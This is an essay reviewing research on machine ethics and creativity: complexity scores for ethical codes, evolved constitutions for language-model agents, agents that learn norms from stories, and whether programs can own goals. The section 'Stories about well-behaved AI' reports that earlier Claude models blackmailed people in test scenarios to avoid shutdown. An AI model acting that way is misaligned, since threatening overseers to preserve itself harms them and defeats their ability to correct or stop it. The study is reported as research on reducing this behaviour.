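Logical depth, however, is a poor measure for short texts. Brown and Mondol (2021) point out in *On the Problem of Small Objects* that headlines, poems and other short works cannot be logically deep under the standard definition, because a program that just prints a short enough text is about as short as any other program that produces it, and it runs fast. The same must apply to moral maxims such as "Treat others as you would wish them to treat you", which would have almost no depth even though it condenses a great deal of human experience. Brown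 and Mondol can still separate good short works from ordinary ones by restricting the kinds of model they compare, but nobody has adapted this method to moral principles.

Brown and Ventura want K((O, J) | (C, C′, D)) to be small in typical cases, meaning that a judge given the code, the commentary and the evidence should need little extra information to reach a verdict and justify it. In an unusual case, the judge would have to create new information.

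This formula doesn't quite capture the idea, because it ignores running time. If a short computer program acts as the judge, it can produce every verdict from the code, the commentary and the evidence, so the conditional complexity is never more than about the length of that program. An easy dispute could therefore score the same as one that takes the program a century. Mondol and Brown define a time-limited complexity, the length of the shortest program that finishes within a set time, and a conditional version of it would fit the legal case better.

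### Monstrous codes with good scores

Brown and Ventura raise most of the serious objections to their own approach. One is that no program can compute any of these measures for every string, because it would have to determine which candidate programs ever finish. File-compression software can roughly estimate novelty. Value is harder to estimate. The evidence that an object is deep is a short, slow program that produces it, but an equally short program might produce it faster. Ruling this out would require running every program of that length or less for as long as the slow one takes.

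Useless work can therefore be mistaken for depth. A short program might waste an enormous number of steps before printing a code that a fast program of similar length could have produced. Someone who knew only the slow program would overestimate the code's depth, just as someone who knew only the 100-bit program in the earlier example would put the depth at a billion steps instead of a million. The definition avoids this error by using the fastest of the short programs, but observers can't reliably find that program.

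Brown and Ventura compare this with a cook who cuts the ends off every roast because a parent did, when the parent did so only because the pan was small. A legal commission could spend years rehearsing the same argument and present its code as the product of long thought. Brown and Ventura count this weakness in favour of using the approach in ethics, since it reproduces a common fallacy in human reasoning. That might make the theory useful for explaining why people defer to elaborate codes, but it is a reason not to use the theory to choose one.

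An ethical code can also be deep but useless, because the definition of depth doesn't depend on how often anyone will need the code's guidance. Brown and Ventura imagine an author who works out detailed guidance for situations that never occur, as in the proverbial debate about how many angels can dance on the head of a pin.

Their most troubling example is a program that decides disputes about enslaved people. It learns from cases and laws that all treat slavery as valid. It might then develop a compact system that settles the cases consistently and even gives sophisticated reasons for freeing some people and keeping others in bondage. If its methods differ from those of earlier systems, it also counts as novel. The program could score well on value, novelty and typicality while making an evil practice more efficient, without anything leading it to question slavery itself.

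Small changes to a text can also have large effects. Suppose one criminal code assigns each crime a number of days in jail, and another assigns the same number of weeks:

C₂(crime) = 7 × C₁(crime)

Raising the penalty for a theft from 30 days to 210 barely changes the complexity of the code. More alarmingly, a civil code that determines who owns disputed property gets essentially the same score as one that reaches the opposite verdict every time, just as a photograph would score essentially the same as its negative.

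No measure computed only from the length and speed of programs would distinguish a code that gives a house to its owner from the reversed code, which gives it to a thief. A program that prints either code can print the other with a short added instruction to swap the winner and loser, so their complexities differ by at most the length of that instruction. The swap is also fast, so with a small allowance in c their depths are close too.

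Mondol and Brown acknowledged that their definition of value leaves out cultural context and the observer's point of view, though they thought researchers might model much of that context. Leaving out the observer may mean misjudging a painting's reputation, but when the definition is applied to a property code, it means ignoring the point of view of people who would lose their homes.

### Constraints, precedent and simulation

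Brown and Ventura respond that complexity was never meant to be the only standard. Jokes should also be funny, recipes delicious and legal codes fair, and these qualities are specific to their domains. They suggest using such requirements to limit which codes are acceptable, then using the complexity measures to guide the search among those codes. Alternatively, the agent could try to satisfy both kinds of standard together.

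Constraints on which ethical codes are acceptable work against harms that people can name in advance. A rule that no code may permit murder excludes every code that does, however sophisticated its reasoning. But then the constraint determines which codes are acceptable, and the complexity measures only rank those that remain. The ranking has some use, because people can apply and check a concise, consistent code more easily than a sprawling one. It doesn't settle who writes the constraints, and a legislator in a slave-owning state might well have required every acceptable code to protect slave owners' property.

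Brown and Ventura propose using precedent to prevent the reversed property code. A program that may accept only codes that agree with existing decisions will reject one that gives every house to the wrong party, and it will also detect criminal sentences seven times as long as usual. Brown and Ventura consider this the only way to avoid the problem, but they regret that it gives the program less room to find the new ethical systems they had hoped for.

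Relying on precedent causes a more serious problem than lost novelty. In the slavery example, the program went wrong by following its precedents too closely. A rule of consistency that protects homeowners from a reversed code would also protect slaveholders from abolition. To treat the two cases differently, the program would need a way to determine which precedents should be kept, an ethical question that neither precedent nor complexity can answer. Constraints could exclude slavery and leave precedent to guide the ordinary cases, but only if somebody had already recognised slavery as wrong.

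Brown and Ventura's most promising suggestion is simulation, which Ventura and Gates had briefly raised. Many computational agents would operate under a proposed ethics while researchers measured the results. For example, self-driving cars with different ethical systems could face the same dangerous situations, or a program that drafts traffic laws could test each draft on simulated traffic. Designers would use the first simulation to evaluate an ethics for an agent, while the program in the second would use simulation as part of its own creative process. Brown and Ventura hope such experiments could provide estimates of a system's complexity and fairness.

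Unlike constraints and precedent, simulation can reveal consequences that nobody has written down. It would show the jail population rising under the code that turns days into weeks, and it might show that an elaborate provision never applies to anyone. But somebody still has to decide what to measure. A simulated slave economy could look orderly and productive if the score counted total output and left out the freedom of the enslaved. The reversed property code would score badly only if the simulation recorded that the losing party had a rightful claim.

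### Evolved constitutions

Brown and Ventura note that neither the 2018 proposal nor the complexity framework came with a practical implementation, and they largely leave building one to future work. Nobody in computational creativity appears to have built one since. Outside the field, programs have chosen norms for some time. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* mentions work by Serramia and colleagues in which agents select norms by solving an optimisation problem. More recent systems come closer to the meta level because they write rules as well as select them.

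The nearest equivalent is *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026). It cites neither Ventura and Gates nor Brown and Ventura, but it describes a program that creates codes of behaviour and evaluates them by simulation. Each code, or constitution, is a prioritised list of rules in ordinary language. Six agents built on a language model follow the rules on a six-by-six grid, where they collect wood, stone and gems for two team projects. Every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so at most two agents remain after forty turns, whatever the rules are.

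The researchers score each simulated society by

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

where P is the share of the projects completed, V the share of agents still alive, and C the frequency of aggressive acts, all from 0 to 1. A language model proposes changes to the constitutions, the simulation scores the results, and the search builds mostly on the better ones for up to thirty rounds. Kumar and colleagues then compared the winner with three other constitutions over ten runs each:

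| Constitution | Projects completed | Agents surviving | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage opponents, hoard resources, put yourself first | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by the language model Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution came close to the highest possible score of 0.6. Its first rule is to deposit needed resources immediately, and its seventh and last is to avoid aggression unless attacked. Agents under the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules spent 62.2% of their actions on social behaviour such as sending messages, apparently because they took helpfulness and honesty as reasons to keep announcing where they were. Under the evolved rules, the share was 0.9%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that specific instructions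 coordinate agents better than abstract principles, which was clearly the case in this game.

A program can create a code of conduct, test it on simulated agents and outperform a simple human-designed one. The result only partly meets Ventura and Gates's criteria. The rules are easy to understand, and the search kept a varied collection of candidates but didn't score them for novelty. Fairness was measured only through the survival rate, which was the same for the three peaceful or mostly peaceful constitutions, so almost all of the evolved code's advantage came from productivity. Its generality is unknown, since Kumar and colleagues leave open whether the rules would work in other environments, and an instruction to deposit wood immediately has little application outside the game.

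The experiment also partly resembles the slavery example. Under the evolved code, agents keep their contributions above the level at which the Overseer would eliminate them, and the code helps them work efficiently under that threat. The search could not produce a code that abolished the Overseer, because the designers had made the eliminations part of the environment. A high score shows only that the rules suit this society, which may itself be unacceptable.

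Kumar and colleagues describe their cooperative norms as discovered rather than prescribed. Nobody wrote the individual rules in advance, but the score used to evaluate them already rewarded joint projects and penalised aggression. The score combines output, survival and conflict, which they justify by utilitarian concern for total output, Rawls's concern for the worst off, and the principle that people should not harm others. The evolved, "helpful, harmless and honest" and sabotage constitutions ranked in the same order under all 27 combinations of weights they tested, but this doesn't test the choice of what to measure. Kumar and colleagues themselves cite the view in welfare economics that any such formula requires value judgements.

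The same kind of search can produce rules for opposite purposes. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), two factions, Blue and Red, evolve constitutions against each other. In one setting, each faction tries to raise its own score. In another, Red's target is 1 minus Blue's score, so a constitution is better for Red the worse it makes Blue do. Red's search method would be the same in both settings, and only the target determines whether lowering Blue's score counts as success.

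*Internal vs. External* (2026) compares evolutionary search with letting the agents choose their own rules. In the evolutionary version, the search starts with no rules and follows an instruction to "evolve rules that maximize S". In the other version, the agents debate proposed amendments and then vote on each one, giving brief reasons. This version does not need an outside score to select the winning amendment, so the choice depends on the standards the agents bring to the vote.

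## Learning human values from stories

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, then both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed that a program able to understand stories could learn the values a culture holds tacitly. They came to the idea from research on story generation. Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil, We Should Teach It to Read* describes their starting point, a program called Scheherazade that learned from existing stories to create interactive fiction. A program that has learned what usually happens on a trip to the bank can tell a story about one, and Riedl and Harrison wanted to use the same knowledge to guide behaviour in a new system called Quixote.

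The argument for learning values from stories starts from the difficulty of listing everything an agent should not do. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) observed that humanity has no user manual for a computer to scan, but every culture has fiction. He proposed treating characters' actions as demonstrations of proper behaviour in hypothetical situations, from eating at a restaurant to saving the world.

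### Turning stories into a reward

Harrison and Riedl described the mechanism in two further papers that year. Crowd workers first write short, literal accounts of the same task. The accounts differ in wording, skip steps and contain mistakes, so software groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that fit no group. It then compares the events in pairs to build a plot graph:

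G = ⟨E, P, M⟩

E is the set of events. P records which events must come before others, and M records which events never occur in the same story. In a graph for a trip to the pharmacy, P might require withdrawing money before buying medicine, and M might rule out buying both a strong drug and a weak one in the same story.

The system lays out every story the graph allows as a tree, in which each path from root to leaf is one complete story. The agent keeps track of its place in this tree so that it can't, for example, go in and out of a building forever to collect the reward for entering.

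The tree then supplies the reward for a Markov decision process. An action that moves the agent to the next event in a story earns points, and any other action costs one point. In Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, the points depend on how common the event is:

reward(e) = b × (share of stories that contain e)

Here b is a base reward that the designer chooses for the environment. The reward is b for an event that appears in every story and b/2 for an event that appears in half of them.

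### The pharmacy errand

Harrison and Riedl tested this reward in a small grid world with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home a drug, preferably the strong one, which required money and a prescription. It could also steal what it needed. An agent rewarded only for getting the strong drug would tend to steal it, because theft took the fewest actions.

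An invented example, using their base reward of 10, shows how the stories change this. Suppose an honest trip takes 40 actions, and eight of them complete events that occur in every story. The agent earns 8 × 10 − 32 × 1 = 48 points. If a theft takes 15 actions, and only leaving the house follows the story because the graph puts the bank before the pharmacy, the agent earns 1 × 10 − 14 × 1 = −4 points.

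After 200,000 practice runs, the agent had learned to visit the clinic, withdraw money, buy the strong drug and go home. If it didn't get a prescription at the clinic, it tried the doctor's office after the bank. If that failed too, it bought the weak drug, which needed no prescription.

The test supports only part of the proposal. Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph, with its 213 possible stories, by hand and also matched its events to the agent's world by hand. They showed that a graph of acceptable behaviour can steer an agent, but not that software can extract such a graph from stories.

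They also included the weak drug so that the agent would always have an honest way to finish. Without it, an agent that failed to get a prescription could finish the errand only by stealing. Stealing would then be its best choice, since every extra action lowers its score by a point. In a passage that Vice quotes, Riedl and Harrison conceded that "extreme circumstances" might still lead to "psychotic-appearing behavior".

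### The same method robs a bank

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, used a bank robbery for a test with real crowdsourced stories. They collected 60 accounts of how John, a robber, might hold up Sally, a teller. After cleaning, these yielded about 350,000 plots, most of which differed only in the order of events. Software then compared the wording of each event with the 97 actions available in the simulated bank and kept matches above a similarity threshold.

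| Similarity threshold | Plots remaining | Nodes in the tree | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery without the police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Nearly the same robbery as with hand-made matches |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | A robbery in which showing Sally the gun counts as many different events |

When John was rewarded only for leaving with the money, he opened the cash register, took the money and walked out without interacting with anyone. When he was trained with the stories, he robbed the bank in a way people would recognise as a robbery. This is what a game designer would want, and Harrison and Riedl presented the system as a way for non-programmers to train game characters.

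The same method produced both an honest customer and a conventional robber because the reward measures conformity to whatever stories the designer collects. This makes the result awkward evidence about values. In Harrison and Riedl's sample story, the police catch John and a court convicts him. But at the strictest threshold, the software found no match for the actions of the police, so the agent learned the robbery but not its consequences.

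### A classifier of proper behaviour

A plot graph covers only one task, and people may not tell stories about that task in enough detail. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) gives driving as an example. Riedl, Harrison and their students next looked for a standard that an agent could apply to different tasks.

*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) uses *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the characters' names label every action as proper or improper. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from the strip, replaced the names with pronouns, and trained language models on half of the sentences to recognise which character was acting. The best model, a version of BERT, classified 90.8% of the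 remaining sentences correctly. Twenty human participants agreed with the comic only 81.8% of the time, so the model had presumably learned some of the strip's own conventions as well as general manners.

Frazier and colleagues call behaviour "normative" if it conforms to what a society expects. Riedl, in a slide in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), uses "normative alignment" to mean biasing AI towards such behaviour. McKinlay and colleagues use the same phrase for a different problem, deciding which values a system should follow.

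In a more important test, Frazier and colleagues tried the classifier on other fiction, using plot points from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, and summaries of science fiction. The BERT model scored 74.1% on *Plotto* without further training. Its reported precision and recall imply that only about a quarter of the plot points were normative, so a program that labelled every plot point non-normative would have scored about the same, although unlike the model it would have identified none of the normative ones. On science fiction, the best score without further training was 73.1%, against about 62% for always giving the more common answer. Training on some labelled examples raised the best scores to 83.8% on *Plotto* and 87.4% on science fiction, a much clearer improvement.

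The scores also cover only the easier cases. Five people labelled each plot event, and Frazier and colleagues dropped events on which the labellers disagreed too much, which removed 345 of 900 plot points from *Plotto* and 355 of 800 science fiction events. The scores are therefore weak evidence of performance on behaviour that people dispute, where an agent would most need guidance.

### Using the classifier to train writers and agents

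Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, used the classifier to change what a program writes. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories, and penalised it for each improper sentence. Their formulas amount to

loss = L × (1 + ρβ(1 − C))

L measures how badly the model predicts the words of the sentence. C is 1 if the classifier accepts the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and β shrinks as training continues. If L is 3 and both ρ and β are 1, an acceptable sentence has a loss of 3 and an improper one has a loss of 6. Training reduces the loss, so the model becomes less likely to write improper sentences.

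After this training, the share of sentences that human judges found improper fell from 58% to 23% for stories about everyday life, from 73% to 53% for *Plotto*, and from 27% to 18% for science fiction. The comic-strip classifier had not transferred well to the everyday stories, so Peng and colleagues collected new labels for them. They also checked whether looking for negative emotion, as some earlier work had done, was enough. In a sample of 600 sentences, sentiment and normativity labels conflicted 47% of the time.

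*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) applied the classifier to actions. In one of its text games, a superhero must get information about a bank robbery and stop it. Beating the informant and shooting the robber is quicker than doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender, so an agent rewarded only for completing the task will tend to choose violence.

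An added reward for good behaviour is hard to tune. The superhero still shoots if the reward is small, but may do so many favours that the robber escapes if it is large. Al Nahian and colleagues had more success with policy shaping, in which the agent learns the task from the ordinary reward and the classifier re-ranks its choices at every step. Suppose the agent would shoot with probability 0.7 and persuade with probability 0.3, and the classifier rates these actions 0.1 and 0.9. One way to combine the numbers is to multiply them, which gives 0.07 and 0.27, so the agent now persuades about four times out of five.

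However, the same action can pass or fail the classifier depending on how the person describing it words the description. To keep their own phrasing from affecting the outcome, Al Nahian and colleagues had crowd workers write the descriptions.

Later systems differed in where they applied the standard for behavior. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used language models with knowledge of social norms to restrict the actions available to an agent called GALAD. The agent played 25 text games annotated to mark thousands of moral choices, from theft to altruism. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) returned to learning from an example story. Its program represents the story's world and the agent's world as networks of facts, and rewards the agent for making its world more like the story's.

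### Stories about well-behaved AI

Researchers can now train a language model on stories without first building a graph or a classifier. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at the AI company Anthropic to address blackmail by earlier Claude models, which sometimes threatened an engineer or executive in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown.

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's safety training, mostly on chats, did not fully prepare the model to act on its own. When it had to, it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story would. These expectations probably came in part from science fiction. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

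They therefore had a language model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories reduced misbehaviour in the tests. In a larger experiment, they added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to documents about the constitution. This reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. A large set of documents with an emphasis on positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

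None of the stories targeted the test scenarios, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. The improvement is therefore better evidence of learning from stories than the pharmacy errand, where the agent followed a script for the task it was performing. The 19% rate is still high, and Kutasov and colleagues present the stories as one part of a larger training process.

The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) goes beyond the experimental evidence. The experiments added good stories without removing the bad ones, so science fiction remains only a plausible explanation of the original behaviour.

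Riedl and Harrison wanted to discover a culture's values in its stories, while Kutasov and colleagues used stories to convey values that Anthropic had already written down. The second approach lets trainers leave conduct they don't want out of the stories, but it requires someone to specify the values, which Riedl and Harrison had hoped to avoid.

### Deceit, revenge and the average story

Existing fiction often admires deceit and revenge, which is a problem for anyone trying to discover values in it. Robin Hood steals, and many thrillers end with the hero killing the person who wronged him. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), the presenter Ira Flatow raised this problem with Riedl, saying that a machine would learn from television that everything was about shooting.

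Riedl replied that machine learning picks up the most common patterns, and that stories about antiheroes are a small minority of those a society produces. Villains also tend to be punished, he argued, so a program should be able to learn that their behaviour ends badly. He told Vice that he was uncomfortable selecting stories, because a curator claims to know better than all of society what is right. He would include everything from the Bible to science fiction. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno told the same reporter that he saw no way to avoid filtering.

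The later experiments favour Moreno's view. Frazier and colleagues used only comics from 1995 to 2017 because social conventions had changed since the strip began, and they cut *Plotto* from 1,462 plot points to 900 to remove racist and misogynistic material. Even then, about three-quarters of the remaining plot points with agreed labels were improper, so how often something happens in fiction would be a poor guide to whether people approve of it.

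Riedl's point about villains is stronger because it is based on how a story treats an act as well as how often the act occurs. But a program must follow the whole plot to use that information. The comic-strip classifier processes one sentence at a time, so it can't connect a theft with the arrest ten pages later.

The relevant average may also differ from a culture's overall average. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, Claude drew on fiction that resembled its own situation, and stories about AI often feature machines that turn on people. Even a large number of novels about kind people may do little to correct that.

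Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier reflects American norms and suggest retraining it on material from other cultures. This is possible in principle, but Peng and colleagues had difficulty finding such material. *Goofus & Gallant* is unusual because its format labels every act, while most cultures' stories leave the reader to judge. Frazier and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could swap the labels and train a model to prefer Goofus's behavior.

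### Norms without reasons

Quixote's agent learned to pay for medicine without learning why people should pay. In a comment quoted in a GreaterWrong post about the paper, Riedl acknowledged that the system had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal". An agent with only this preference cannot tell when an exception is justified.

Learning values from stories is difficult partly because storytellers leave out what everybody knows. Riedl gives the example of news reports about bank robberies, which include only what made each robbery newsworthy. He suggests that a program could infer norms from such reports, since an event worth reporting usually departs from what people expect. He also suggests asking crowd workers for typical stories, which supply the missing steps but seldom the reasons for them. A worker may write that John stands in line without adding that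 pushing in would be unfair to the others.

Fiction can also supply reasons by reporting what a character thinks. In 2016, Riedl noted this advantage over demonstrations, and Kutasov and colleagues deliberately used it. Their stories narrate the AI's decisions and inner state, including how it sets boundaries and handles criticism of itself.

Related experiments in the same paper suggest that including ethical reasons makes training more effective. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. But these examples were transcripts that closely resembled the tests, and Kutasov and colleagues did not report a similar comparison of stories with and without reasons. They say that any stories portraying AI as kind and ethical might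 have worked as well, so the value of the narrated reasons is still uncertain.

### What a writer loses without wrongdoing

Story-writing programs pose a further difficulty, because describing an act is different from approving of it. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without harming anyone. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-2 to describe improper behaviour less often, whether the story presented it as right or wrong, and compared this to teaching the model "to censor itself".

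They recognise that many protagonists must do things such as fight to achieve good ends, and that the classifier can't take this context into account. It would penalise "He lied to the soldiers at the door" whether the man was hiding a refugee or a stolen painting. It could also approve a polite sentence that is part of a cruel plan.

A writer who could depict only approved conduct would lose most plots. *Plotto* bases its advice on the rule that "Purpose, opposed by obstacle, yields conflict", and much of the conflict in fiction comes from people behaving badly. The writer would lose moral stories too. George Washington has to chop down the cherry tree before he can confess to it. *Goofus & Gallant*, the comic strip used to train the classifier, teaches by contrasting Gallant with the badly behaved Goofus, so a program that obeyed the classifier perfectly could not write it.

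The penalty may also make GPT-2's output less surprising. Frazier and colleagues asked the people labelling *Plotto* to consider whether each character's behaviour would be surprising in its context. Peng and colleagues then adapted their classifier to *Plotto* and science fiction and used it to penalise GPT-2. If the labels partly record surprise, the penalty discourages a quality that Boden required of creative work.

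Peng and colleagues checked that the text remained about as fluent as before, but they did not measure whether the stories became less interesting. A fluent story in which everyone repays their debts may still be dull. Readers would have to compare whole stories for tension, character and interest, and judge separately whether each story made cruelty attractive. They could then accept a scene of revenge in a tragedy but reject the same scene in a recruiting pamphlet.

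When a program can both write stories and take actions, its text alone may not show whether it is doing harm. A good writer should be able to produce a blackmailer's threatening email for a novel, but the same words would have been blackmail in Anthropic's tests, where the model controlled an email account. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that the model treated its situation as a story, its ability to write a villain was harmless until it acted as one. A safeguard would need to distinguish between writing a scene and sending a message.

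## Motives that belong to the agent

The agent in Harrison and Riedl's pharmacy test paid for its medicine because its designers rewarded it for following a story. A person might pay because they fear arrest or think the pharmacist deserves the money. Some computational creativity researchers think this difference in motive also matters for creativity, and that a program cannot be creative in its own right until it has goals of its own.

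### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for its inherent satisfactions, and extrinsic motivation as doing it to reach some separate outcome. A student who does homework for a teacher's approval rather than out of interest is extrinsically motivated. Psychologists often measure intrinsic motivation by giving people a task, telling them the work is over, and leaving them alone with the task and some distractions. The more time people then spend on the task, with nothing to gain from it, the stronger their intrinsic motivation. Ryan and Deci cite a meta-analysis in which almost every kind of tangible reward that people expected for doing a task weakened their intrinsic motivation.

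Christian Guckelsberger's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames*, applies the distinction to creative programs. It describes most of them as extrinsically motivated and argues that this limits both their creativity and how creative they seem to people.

A robot needs a definition that it can compute. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, base theirs on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's work on novelty, surprise and complexity. For them, a situation is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever that information means. They write the interest of a situation e at time t as a reward, r(e, t), and describe three ways to calculate it:

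- Knowledge-based models compare what the robot predicted with what it then sensed. A robot that pushes a ball might earn more reward the further the ball ends up from the predicted spot.
- Competence-based models compare a goal that the robot set itself, such as getting the ball into a cup, with how far it succeeded.
- Morphological models use only the immediate relations between the robot's senses, such as how closely a sound and a movement coincide.

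With the first two, the robot typically loses interest in the ball as it learns. If it predicts that the ball will roll 50 centimetres and the ball rolls 80, a simple knowledge-based reward is the error, 30. Once it has learned to predict 80, the reward is 0.

Oudeyer and Kaplan warn against confusing "intrinsic" with "internal". A child who studies to get a dream job has a motive that is internal, because nobody is applying pressure, but also extrinsic, because the work is a means to something else. They cite searching for food or water to keep the body in balance as a typical motive that is not intrinsic.

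### Questioning The Painting Fool

*Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2017) describes a thought experiment in which people judge a program's creativity by questioning it. The program can discuss anything but must always tell the truth, whereas a machine in the Turing test tries to pass for a person.

Their main example is The Painting Fool, a program that Colton built in the hope that people would one day take it seriously as an artist. At an exhibition called "You Can't Know my Mind", it painted portraits and commented on each. If a visitor asked why it had painted a portrait in a certain way, it could truthfully answer that a newspaper article had set its simulated mood. If the visitor asked why it was reading the newspaper, it would have to answer that its programmer had told it to. Further questions would lead back to the programmer's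 own aim, which was to make the program appear more creative by giving it an interesting backstory.

Michael Cook and Colton had developed a way for programs to invent consistent preferences, such as a liking for certain colours. This lets a program answer one more question, but the visitor can then ask why it invents preferences at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent acts intentionally in its own right only if its actions serve goals that it owns.
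2. An agent owns a goal only if the goal arises from its own concerns, so that things in the world matter to the agent itself.
3. Existing creative programs, if questioned for long enough, can explain their actions only by citing their designers' goals.
4. Existing creative programs therefore do not own their goals, and are not intentional creative agents in their own right.

Guckelsberger and colleagues don't rule out calling such programs creative. They think people will always dispute the concept of creativity, and they accept that many visitors would judge The Painting Fool by its pictures alone.

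The second premise is the most open to challenge, because people get their goals from others too. Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledge that a human artist's values come from a network of influences, but they think a program's values come only from other people. Ryan and Deci judge ownership differently. In their account, a goal that starts outside a person can gradually become that person's own. A child may at first tell the truth to avoid punishment, later to avoid feeling guilty, and finally because they have accepted that honesty matters, at which point the value is their own even though it came from a parent.

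If this is right, where a goal came from does not determine whose it is. But an agent can make a goal its own by accepting it only if it could also have rejected it, and nothing in The Painting Fool's design gives it a basis for rejecting a goal. A weaker version of the argument therefore still holds, which is that we need an explanation of how anything could matter to a program.

### Value from staying in existence

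Giving a program a body does not give it motives of its own. Shimon, a robot that improvises on the marimba with a human pianist, uses its movements to shape its music, but its designers fixed its goals, and it fails when the pianist departs from the expected pattern. Intrinsic motivation in Oudeyer and Kaplan's sense is not enough either. Guckelsberger and colleagues ask why a given agent should seek out new experiences instead of hiding in a dark room. If the only answer is that a programmer chose a curiosity formula, the motive still comes from the designer.

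Their solution comes from enactive cognitive science, which holds that living things make sense of the world through their own activity. Froese and Ziemke (2009) had already applied this view to AI in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. They point out that a thermostat behaves as if it had the goal of keeping a room warm, but the goal belongs to whoever installed it. They argue that the same is true of a robot with two inputs labelled "hunger" and "thirst", because the inputs affect what the robot does but only an observer takes them to mean hunger and thirst.

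Froese and Ziemke take the missing element from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared living things with a target-seeking torpedo. A torpedo still exists when it is switched off, but an organism's existence is precarious because it must keep taking in food and rebuilding itself to survive. Jonas concluded that an organism has at least one concern of its own, to continue existing. According to Guckelsberger and colleagues, the chain of questions can stop at this concern.

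From this, Froese and Ziemke derive two conditions for an agent with goals of its own. The first is constitutive autonomy, which means that the system generates its own identity. A living cell does this because its chemistry builds the membrane that holds the chemistry together. Things are good or bad for the cell depending on whether they help sustain this process or stop it.

That alone gives the cell only two values, existing and not existing. The other condition, adaptivity, adds degrees. An adaptive system detects when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and acts to turn back. Suppose a cell dies above 45°C. If the temperature is 43°C and rising, an adaptive cell moves towards cooler water, but if the temperature is falling, it has less need to move. The limit has to come from the cell's own make-up. A robot that avoids 45°C because an engineer programmed that number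 has an adaptive routine but lacks constitutive autonomy.

Guckelsberger and colleagues then argue that no organism can carry a ready-made response to every threat, because the extra machinery would require energy and materials. It must sometimes respond in a new way, and a response that keeps it alive is valuable to it. They call this "adaptive creativity". Since it meets the usual requirements of novelty and value, they conclude that every living being can be creative.

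The account explains how something could matter to an agent, but there is a large gap between a cell escaping heat and a poet revising a sonnet, which may do nothing for the poet's survival. Guckelsberger and colleagues hypothesize that agents which keep moving further from danger, by changing their surroundings or cooperating, might develop more complex creativity. They call the gap one of the biggest challenges for their approach. They also share Froese and Ziemke's caution that the two conditions may be necessary but not sufficient.

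The account also fits badly with the computational definition of intrinsic motivation. Oudeyer and Kaplan don't count seeking food to stay alive as an intrinsic motive, but for Guckelsberger and colleagues, staying alive is what makes a motive the agent's own. A hungry animal can therefore have goals of its own that aren't intrinsic motives, while a curious robot can be intrinsically motivated by goals that aren't its own. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge propose a measure called empowerment, which they think satisfies both accounts. It tracks how much an agent's actions could affect what the agent later perceives.

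Building such an agent raises The Painting Fool's problem again. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) count even a built-in need to keep the battery charged as the designer's purpose. Guckelsberger and Salge describe a less direct method, in which the designer sets up only the surroundings and lets a self-maintaining system emerge. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) treats precariousness as something to engineer and inspect, and requires an artificial language user to have a body, take part in exchanges with others, and depend for its continued existence on how those exchanges go. If a designer chose these conditions to produce an agent that cares, one could still ask whether the caring was the designer's idea.

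### Embodiment distance

If an agent values things by their effect on its own survival, what it values will depend on its body. Guckelsberger and colleagues call the difference between its body and a human's the "embodiment distance". The agent may have different senses, move differently and need different materials. The greater the distance, the more likely people are to misjudge what the agent makes.

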